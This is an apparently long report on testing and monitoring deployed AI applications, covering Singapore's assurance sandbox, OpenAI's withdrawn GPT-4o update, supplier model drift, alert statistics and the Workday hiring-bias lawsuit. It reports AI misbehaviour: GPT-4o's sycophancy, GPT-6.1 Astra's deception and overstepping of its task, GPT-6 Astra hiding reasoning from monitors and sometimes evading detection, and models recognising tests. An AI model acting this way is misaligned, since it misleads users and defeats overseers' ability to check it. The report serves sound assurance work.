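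The most common obstacle was a lack of suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs reported. Five had trouble with the application's speed or with technical access to it, and five had trouble with confidentiality or security. Four could not see enough of the application's intermediate steps, which rules out the kind of testing that SoftServe did. Three found it hard to repeat a result because the application gave different answers to the same question.

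Records of real use would have been the most realistic test data, but AI Verify Foundation notes that testers could not use them during the pilot, although 16 of the applications already had users. Some applications do not keep detailed enough records, and others keep records that would need personal details removed first. Testers relied on simulated situations for ten applications, data written or collected for the particular use for nine, hostile prompts for seven and ready-made benchmarks for five. The tests could therefore reveal faults but not reliably show how often real users encountered them.

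For applications with a human in the loop, the foundation suggests an easier way to gather evidence, which is to look at how often that person ignores or overrules the output. A rising rate would be a warning, although a low one might only mean that the person had stopped checking.

### Results that the organisers did not see

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how firms went about testing but almost nothing about how safe the 17 applications were. All of them might have passed, or several might have failed badly and stayed in use. PRISM Eval planned to test AskMax, let the airport make improvements and then test it again. This is a sensible way to reduce harm, but the public cannot tell whether AskMax improved.

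Companies probably would not have taken part without secrecy, since few banks would volunteer for a test if a government publication might report their failures. But the organisers could have asked for totals without names, such as how many applications failed at least one test and how many of those passed after changes. Those figures would have shown whether outside testing finds faults that companies' own tests miss, which is the main reason to pay for it.

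### The Global AI Assurance Sandbox

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each round of testing lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The 30 appear to include the pilot's 17, because the foundation has published 13 new case studies.

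The new applications include a chatbot that offers early emotional support to children and young people, and one that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) shows that three deployers from the pilot, including Changi General Hospital, returned for another test. This suggests they found the first one useful, although some may have paid little for it.

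The terms in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) still let participants keep their scores private but require them to publish their methods and difficulties. The Sandbox doesn't certify applications, and participants can decline to have regulators involved.

AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes one test in fairly full detail. SAVOS, made by the recruitment company impress.ai, scores CVs and interviews candidates by chat, and it conducts the interviews without a human in the loop. Asenion tested it over four months for five risks, including bias. To test for bias, Asenion invented CVs and calculated impact ratios between groups. In the tests with hostile prompts, Asenion stopped testing for a risk as soon as one attack succeeded. Otherwise it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no more than 1%, which takes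 about 300 attacks without a success.

Stopping at the first success saves money and suits a hard gate, but it leaves the developer with little idea of how common the fault is, and so no baseline for judging a partial repair. A model judge graded the replies, and "assurance engineers and developers" could overrule it. This is a reasonable safeguard against grading errors, but readers would need to know how many failures became passes and who changed them, and the case study reports neither.

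Singapore has also begun to accredit testing firms. On 14 October 2026 the foundation named the first five, all of which had taken part in the pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. On the same day IMDA released a second Starter Kit, for testing agents, which draws on the Sandbox and tells testers to examine an agent's actions throughout a task, as AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports.

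Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that it does not guarantee the safety of any application, and that the assessment does not cover later changes to an application. The criteria published before the launch cover technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, but do not mention independence from the client, which ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers. Independence matters because some testers also sell products for fixing faults. Guardrails AI, which tested AskMax, makes filters for language-model applications, so it could profit from finding faults as well as from pleasing a customer.

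## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update: monitoring after release

A test shows how an application behaves on the day of the test, but the supplier can change the underlying model the next day. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, its chatbot, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both are the company's accounts of its own mistake, though the second includes details that reflect badly on it.

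This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, often with answers that look better to the people rating them without being better. Besides complimenting users, the updated GPT-4o validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

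### What changed in training

OpenAI updates a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, details remembered about the user, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

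An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put his savings into a doubtful business. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval. If approval has a tenth of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.86 to 0.63. If approval has half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering answer wins whenever approval has more than about 43% of the weight.

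In its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who asks about a business plan might give the answer a thumbs-up seconds after reading it, long before they can know whether the business will fail.

### Good results and uneasy testers

OpenAI had several chances to stop the update before release.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
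|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored questions | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No failure reported | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions |

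The trial was an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns. But the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, so users' approval was weak evidence that the training had gone well. A flattering model would probably do well in such a trial.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But the company, one of the best-equipped in the field, had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

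The expert testers did not identify the fault either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates, and a company that held back every such update would release very little. But OpenAI's staff could have followed up with little effort by writing a couple of hundred questions like those from users with bad plans or false beliefs, putting them to the old and new versions, and comparing how often each agreed with the user.

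OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, offer some users early trials, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a fault was testers' judgement. This last promise matters most because it would have changed the decision in April. Outsiders will find it hard to check,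 since OpenAI did not explain how much doubt among its testers would block a release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured how well it kept to its authorised task and how well it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More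 Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

These were alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training and thresholds that summer after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the earlier GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation, in place by early September, that could block even internal use of a model.

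The decision is good evidence that a failed test can now stop a release at OpenAI, at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will keep its 2025 promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra's faults appeared in the measurements, whereas GPT-4o's measurements looked good and only some of the testers had doubts. Whether OpenAI would now hold back a model because of testers' doubts alone remains unknown.

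### Models that recognise tests

Good results before release are also less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about each record, choosing the questions that worked best for that model.

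The researchers scored the models by AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Models show this ability when asked, but that does not mean they think about tests unprompted or behave better during them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detection and changed behaviour as separate questions and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they confuse the two. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested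 had little effect on what they did. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned so often that it was being evaluated.

A deployer can respond by making its tests resemble real use and then checking the results against real conversations. A shop's testers might write crisis messages in tidy paragraphs, while real customers send three misspelt words in the middle of a complaint about a parcel. Suppose the shop's chatbot mishandles none of 300 test chats and then four of the first 200 real ones. The model may have behaved differently because the chats looked like tests, or the tests may have been too easy. In either case, the shop should rely on the results from the real chats.

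### When the supplier changes the model

OpenAI's two accounts concern ChatGPT, but other companies' applications face the same problem. An application usually calls a model by name, and Kaplan notes that suppliers update models without changing their names. He cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If a shop had tested its chatbot before such a change, its results would have been valid only for the earlier version of the model.

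The simplest protection is to stay on a fixed version of the model. Some suppliers offer a version that stays the same, alongside a general name that moves to each new release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends fixed versions wherever they are available, so that the deployer decides when to change. The shop would then miss some improvements, including safety fixes, until it had tested and adopted them. It would also have to change eventually, because suppliers retire old versions. A shop that buys a finished chatbot may not be able to choose the version, and would then need a contractual right to notice of changes.

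The deployer's own changes need the same care. Commey added generic rules, of the kind a developer might expect to help, to the prompts of a small model that answered questions from documents. The number of answers that passed a check on their content and citations fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. In the same study, other additions improved results on a different task. Commey advises keeping a set of 50 to 200 test questions and running it after every change to the instructions or the model.

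If the new version passes, Commey would release it to only 5–10% of users for a day or two. Staff would watch response times, errors and feedback, and restore the old version if these worsened. This limits how many people a bad update reaches, but it might not have caught the GPT-4o fault, because users' feedback on that update was favourable. A company that tests an update on a few users therefore also needs someone to read the model's answers.

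### Comparing answers with a stored baseline

Because a model's answers to the same question vary, comparing one answer from before an update with one from after it reveals little about what the update changed. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) suggests asking the question many times, grouping the answers by meaning and recording the share in each group. The deployer repeats this later and measures how much the shares have changed. This method needs only the model's answers, so it works even when the supplier keeps the model's workings secret.

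One of their measures is total variation distance:

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of answer *i* before and after the change. *D* is 0 if nothing has moved and 1 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common. Suppose the shop asks 100 times about a refund that it owes.

| Answer | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly offers the refund | 96 | 88 |
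| Wrongly refuses it | 3 | 10 |
| Passes the customer to staff | 1 | 2 |

Here *D* is ½ (0.08 + 0.07 + 0.01) = 0.08. *D* would be the same if the columns were swapped and the chatbot had improved, so it measures change, not harm. The shop should therefore look at the wrongful refusals separately.

The rise from 3 to 10 could also be chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the update had made no difference. With 400 repetitions and a rise from 12 to 40, the probability would be well below one in 1,000. To measure the effect of chance, Kaplan first compares two samples from the unchanged model. In a comparison of early GPT models that he cites, answers from the same version differed between runs in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7% for another.

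A baseline also holds only for the exact wording of the question. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model 100 times to classify a borrower whose debt payments took 40% of income, under a rule that plainly made this a medium risk. The share of wrong answers depended strongly on how they worded the request, and in some cases asking the model to review the figures increased it. Each repetition also costs money, and rare answers may never appear.

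In his own experiments, Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to create a known amount of drift. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, but the scores for some individual kinds did. The shop could therefore miss a change if it tracked only an overall score, so it should keep separate baselines for refunds and crisis chats.

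The other problem is that step-by-step reasoning can hide the effects of harmful training. One model that reasons before answering still answered like a properly trained model after three-quarters of its training advice had been harmful. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the model's answers drifted. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and on this evidence they should repeat their tests when they do. The result comes from one small model, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in the models that companies usually buy.

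If the same version of a model judge grades both sets of answers, its consistent biases largely cancel out in the comparison, so the shop should keep the judge's version fixed too.

### From a logged chat to a withdrawal

Baseline tests repeat questions that somebody thought to ask. Monitoring looks at what customers actually asked, and most monitoring systems combine the following steps.

| Step | What happens at the shop | What it can miss |
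|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software saves each chat with the date, the model version and the documents the chatbot used | What the customer did afterwards |
| Filtering | Software checks each message and reply, then blocks or flags some | Unfamiliar kinds of harm, or harm that builds up over many innocent-looking messages |
| Sampling | Software selects some chats at random and more from risky subjects | Rare faults |
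| Automated grading | A model judge marks chats against written criteria | Faults that the criteria leave out |
| Complaints | Customers press a button or contact staff | Customers who believed a wrong answer, enjoyed it or gave up |
| Alerts | Software notifies staff of a grave case, or when a count passes a limit | Slow changes, and harm to a small group hidden in an average |
| Human review | A trained person reads the chat and decides what to do | Errors outside that person's knowledge, or made in haste |
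| Withdrawal | A named person restores the old version or switches the chatbot off | People it has already harmed |

Random sampling is good for finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the shop's staff read a random 1% of its 200,000 monthly chats, they would expect to see about 20 of the 2,000 refund errors, but would have only about a 2% chance (1 − 0.99²) of seeing either of the two mishandled crisis chats. A filter that picks out chats about crises gives them a much better chance, though they still need to read some random chats to catch what the filter misses.

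Complaints, by contrast, can reveal a fault that nobody at the company had imagined. OpenAI had so many users that it could learn a lot in a weekend even if very few of them complained. A shop with a few thousand customers a day might need weeks to learn as much. Counts of messages and users, like those TVS collected for its assistant, would probably not have helped either company, since people may well talk more to a chatbot that flatters them.

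Some suppliers now monitor on a large scale. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began checking for signs of misaligned behaviour in all outside use where the model operates other software, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI also reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that the monitors read, and that it could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to. A deployer should therefore treat the supplier's monitoring as a useful addition to its own.

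To be able to withdraw an update, the shop should keep the earlier instructions and documents as well as the earlier model version, and decide in advance who can restore them at a weekend. If the supplier has retired the old model, the shop may have to send customers to staff instead. Restoring the old version does not compensate the customers whom the chatbot wrongly refused, so the shop also needs its logs to find them and pay each one the $40.

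### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an application handles a million chats, of which 1,000 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This sounds accurate, but it produces

- 950 real alerts (95% of 1,000), and
- 9,990 false ones (1% of 999,000).

Of the 10,940 alerts, fewer than 9% are real, and the detector still misses 50 harmful chats. In general, if a share *b* of chats is harmful, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

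*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When harm is rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so most alerts are false alarms unless *f* is also very small. At three minutes each, the 10,940 alerts would take about 547 hours to review. Staff who find nothing wrong in ten alerts out of eleven may start to skim and miss real cases the detector flagged.

| Detector | Alerts | Share real | Harmful chats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
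| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% | 50 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,980 | 9.0% | 10 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% | 50 |
| First detector, then a judge that keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | About 1,350 | 63% | 145 |

Reducing false alarms cuts the workload sharply, while catching more of the harmful chats barely affects it. Adding a judge cuts the workload further but nearly triples the number of missed cases. That may be acceptable for wrong refund advice, but for crisis chats the shop would do better to pay for the reviewers. If one chat in 1,000 involved a crisis, the first detector would raise about 2,190 alerts a month, or 73 a day, and catch 190 of the 200 customers in crisis. A quick first look at an alert is safer than none, and skimming the alerts for two or three hours a day would leave time to read the worrying ones properly.

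If the filter blocks chats instead of flagging them, each of the 9,990 false alarms means the application refuses someone for no good reason, and some of those people may have asked an urgent question about their health. One compromise is to block only when the filter's confidence is very high and send doubtful cases to a person.

A deployer needs to measure a filter's error rates on its own chats. If the filter wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless chats, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could reasonably be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Over a million harmless chats, that would mean roughly 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms.

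An overall rate can also hide a failure in one language. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 harmful chats are in English and 100 in Welsh, and the filter catches 97% of the English ones and 70% of the Welsh ones. It catches 94% overall but misses 30% of the harmful Welsh chats. The shop should test each language its customers use, with enough harmful and harmless chats to estimate both kinds of error. Translating the English examples is a start, but people in distress use idioms that a translator might not think of. If the filter is weak in one language and the subject is serious, the shop can send every chat in that language to a person until it has a better method.

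### What logging costs in privacy

A complete log is the most useful record for finding harm and also the most intrusive. Customers tell a chatbot their addresses, their illnesses and sometimes that they want to die, and many won't expect an employee to read what they write. A thief or a curious employee with access to the log could harm those customers. If an outside firm grades the conversations, it may hold a second copy of the log.

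In the example above, reviewers would read 9,990 harmless conversations to find 950 harmful ones. A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms, which would protect users' privacy and save reviewers time.

The shop can have software remove names and addresses before it saves a chat, but no such software is perfect. If 60,000 of the 200,000 monthly chats contained personal details and the software missed 5% of those chats, 3,000 chats a month would still identify somebody. Removing names may not be enough, because a customer who describes her rare illness and mentions her small town can be identified without her name. Removing every link to the customer would also prevent the shop from finding the people it owes a refund.

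The shop could reasonably store chats for a short period, keep the key that links them to customers separately, and let only trained reviewers see both. It could keep counts, such as the monthly error rate, for much longer. How long it should keep the chats depends on the harm. Thirty days might be enough for a wrong delivery date, but a customer may not discover for several months that the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline for a refund, and by then the shop would have deleted the chat that could prove it.

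## Workday: what a supplier's assurances are worth

A company that buys a finished application depends largely on its supplier's assurances. Workday, an American company that sells software for hiring and managing staff, offers many such assurances. It is also the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in which job applicants allege that its screening software disadvantaged them because of age, race, sex or disability. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

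### The allegations and the tools

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One of those jobs was much the same as the one he was already doing at the company as a contractor. Another company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that nobody had read the application.

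The strength of 100 rejections as evidence of discrimination depends on how often similar applicants succeed. If each application independently had a 5% chance of success, 100 failures in a row would occur about 0.6% of the time. With a 2% chance, it would be about 13%. The results are not really independent, because a weak CV would count against the applicant at every company. The rejections are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove discrimination.

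By November 2026 the dispute centred on three features.

| Feature | What it does | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, then rates the match, for example as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" | Workday |
| Spotlight | Grades from A to D how well an application fits the job | HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 |
| Fetch | Suggests past applicants to recruiters | HiredScore |

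Mobley also alleges that a fourth feature, Workday Assessment Connector, can learn an employer's dislike of certain groups and recommend them less often. Workday told the court that this feature only connects employers to other firms' AI.

The court's 2024 and 2025 orders describe the technology as AI and machine learning, but do not establish that any of the features uses a large language model. The case still matters to companies that screen applicants with language models, because the ruling on liability depended on the task an employer hands over, not on the kind of software that does it.

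### Suppliers as agents of employers

American laws against job discrimination apply to employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was a software vendor and therefore none of these. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July she ruled that the new version could proceed in part. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim, so Lin made no finding about what the software did.

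Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find people for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Employers have traditionally decided whom to reject and whom to interview, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that they had delegated some of this work to Workday's tools. She thought it made no difference whether a person or a program did the work, because otherwise an employer could avoid the law by buying software to do what it could not lawfully hire another firm to do.

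Two hypothetical cases show when she would treat a software vendor as an employer's agent. In one, an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer chose the rule and the program only applied it. In the other, a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers that buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. In the second case, therefore, nobody would be liable unless the vendor were liable as an agent.

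Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. Lin allowed the claims of disparate impact to proceed. These concern a practice that significantly disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday therefore cannot answer the remaining claims by showing that it had good intentions, which affects the value of several of its assurances.

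### The collective action

In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants that they could join the age claim. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

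Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, that employers can switch the features on or off, and that applicants' qualifications vary too much for their claims to be handled in one case. It also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so the notice might have to go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the older applicants all share the question of whether the system puts them at a disadvantage. She added that a low score could count as denying a recommendation, even if Workday was right that its system could not reject anyone without the employer's involvement.

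The standard of proof was again low. The order's only direct effect was that applicants would receive a notice, and Workday could challenge the collective after both sides had gathered evidence. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court extended the collective in July 2025 to applicants whom HiredScore's features had assessed, and in December it approved a plan for the notices.

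### The position in late 2026

Mobley and three other named plaintiffs have since broadened the case. In March 2026 Lin again allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed, as Mealey's reported in *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). In June she allowed claims under California's employment law, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, for the law firm Duane Morris) explains that this law makes an agent liable for its own conduct, so plaintiffs can pursue a claim against the supplier without first establishing that the employer is liable. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law, according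 to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still overturn that ruling later.

On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. The classes could be far larger than the collective, because a class action normally includes everyone who fits its description, while people must opt in to a collective action. In its two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made the decisions, and that for the great majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

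Workday points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is fair criticism of the statements as evidence, but it does little to show that the software doesn't discriminate. A tool that reduced older applicants' chance of an interview from 3% to 2% would put them at a serious disadvantage, yet someone who applied for 100 jobs would expect to get no interview for about 98 of them with the tool and 97 without it. Nobody could detect that difference from personal experience; it would take records from many thousands of applications.

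Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

### Who holds the evidence

Workday's own tests for bias and its customers' data on applicants would help to settle the matter. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over either, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

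Beeler held that lawyer-client privilege protected the bias-testing data. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data for legal advice, not for business use, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had publicised its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but the judge held that a company does not lose the privilege merely by mentioning that the tests exist. Lawyers' accounts differ on how much the ruling protects. PYMNTS, summarising an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its audits. If so, the plaintiffs could in principle run their own tests on it.

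The plaintiffs were denied the applicant data for a different reason. Workday stores it, but the customer owns it under Workday's standard contract, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. The contract lets Workday disclose the data under a court order, but Beeler decided that this did not give Workday legal control of it. Some employers that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce certain reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its hiring.

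The privilege may encourage testing, because a company that feared having to publish every bad result might test less or avoid asking awkward questions. But it also lets a supplier advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results from the people the tests are meant to protect. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that they can withhold the results. Knowing that a supplier has tested its product is of little use without the results, so a buyer should ask for tests that the supplier carries out for customers to see.

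### What Workday tells its customers

Workday's *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, a 2026 datasheet for buyers, says that HiredScore's scores never use race, gender or other demographic data, and that its developers remove features correlated with them. The software ignores university names and hobbies, and uses rough distance bands instead of applicants' addresses. The datasheet also says that the software does not automate employment decisions.

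These are sensible precautions. Ignoring the name of a university, for example, would stop the software from penalising Morehouse graduates directly. But a disparate-impact claim concerns results, and a tool can produce unequal results without using any demographic data. Age is particularly hard to remove, because career length reveals it and is often a legitimate qualification. Leaving the decision to a person does not rule out unequal results either. A recruiter with 800 applications may read only those graded A, and in effect reject the rest on the grade alone.

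Workday (2025) announced two outside assessments on 12 June 2025, less than a month after the court allowed the collective action. The certifier Schellman had certified its AI programme under ISO/IEC 42001, and the security company Coalfire had evaluated its practices against NIST's framework. Workday's compliance page links to the certificate and to an attestation for the NIST assessment. It also lists the products the certificate covers, so a buyer can check whether they include the hiring features.

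Neither document could show whether the software treated older applicants fairly, because both concern how Workday manages AI, not the grades its tools give. In its announcement, Workday presents the assessments as validating its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing". A reader could easily take that to mean that somebody had checked the results for fairness.

A third document, Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, summarises an analysis by Secretariat, an outside firm, of real grades. The analysis found no evidence of disparate impact. Secretariat calculated impact ratios, which divide one group's success rate by that of the most successful group. It used six months of applications to Workday itself, for New York-area jobs in the five job profiles with the most applicants. Workday acknowledges that outcomes may differ at other employers,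 with other applicants and settings.

The summary describes data on gender and race but does not mention age or disability. An analysis of some characteristics can miss a large disparity in another. Suppose a tool gives high grades to 250 of 500 applicants under 40 and to 150 of 500 applicants aged 40 or over. The rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for age is 0.6. If half of each age group are women, and women and men of the same age do equally well, then 40% of women and 40% of men get high grades, and the impact ratio for gender is 1.

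Secretariat also left out applicants who did not state their gender or race. That is hard to avoid, but people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

### What a buyer can ask for

Employers are in a better position than applicants because they own the data and can negotiate before signing a contract. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask how a supplier tests for bias and to require contractual assurances about discrimination and access to data.

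| Request | Use to the buyer | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Explains what information the tool uses and what it is unsuitable for | Describes the product in general, not the buyer's settings |
| Test results on the buyer's own data | Shows how the tool treats the buyer's own applicants or customers | A small buyer may have too few cases |
| Notice of changes | Gives time to repeat the tests | Does little good without a right to delay the change or leave |
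| Audit rights | Let an outsider examine records and settings | The supplier may offer only paperwork |
| Incident reports | Warn of faults that other customers have found | The supplier decides what counts as an incident |
| Warranty | Gives the buyer a promise to sue on | May promise effort instead of a result |
| Indemnity | Makes the supplier pay for certain claims by other people | May have a low limit or broad exceptions |

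Tests on the buyer's own data are the most valuable item, but a small buyer may have too few applicants to get a clear result. If an employer had 30 younger applicants and 20 older ones, and the tool gave high grades to 15 and 6 of them, the impact ratio would again be 0.6. But chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than 15% of the time. A supplier with thousands of customers could solve this by pooling their results, with permission, and reporting the totals to all of them.

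The wording of a promise matters as much as its subject. Workday's datasheet says HiredScore's AI is "designed to help ensure" that candidates are treated equitably, which would be difficult to prove false. It would be much easier to enforce a warranty that each group's impact ratio will stay above an agreed figure, measured on data both sides can see. Few suppliers would readily accept this, because the ratio also depends on the employer's applicants and settings. They might be more willing to check the ratio every six months and switch off the feature if it falls below the agreed figure.

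An indemnity determines how the two companies split the cost of a claim. Suppose an employer pays $200,000 a year for a tool, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If a discrimination claim costs the employer $3 million, the employer recovers $200,000 and bears the other $2.8 million. The applicants never signed the contract, so it does not bind them. If Lin's reasoning about agents stands, they may sue the employer, the supplier or both.

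### Pieces Technologies: an error rate in an advertisement

A regulator can hold a supplier to a figure it advertises, even when no customer has negotiated for it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. He relied on the state's general law against deceptive trade practices rather than a law about AI.

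Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. But it agreed to define any such measure it advertised and explain how it was calculated. It also had to tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

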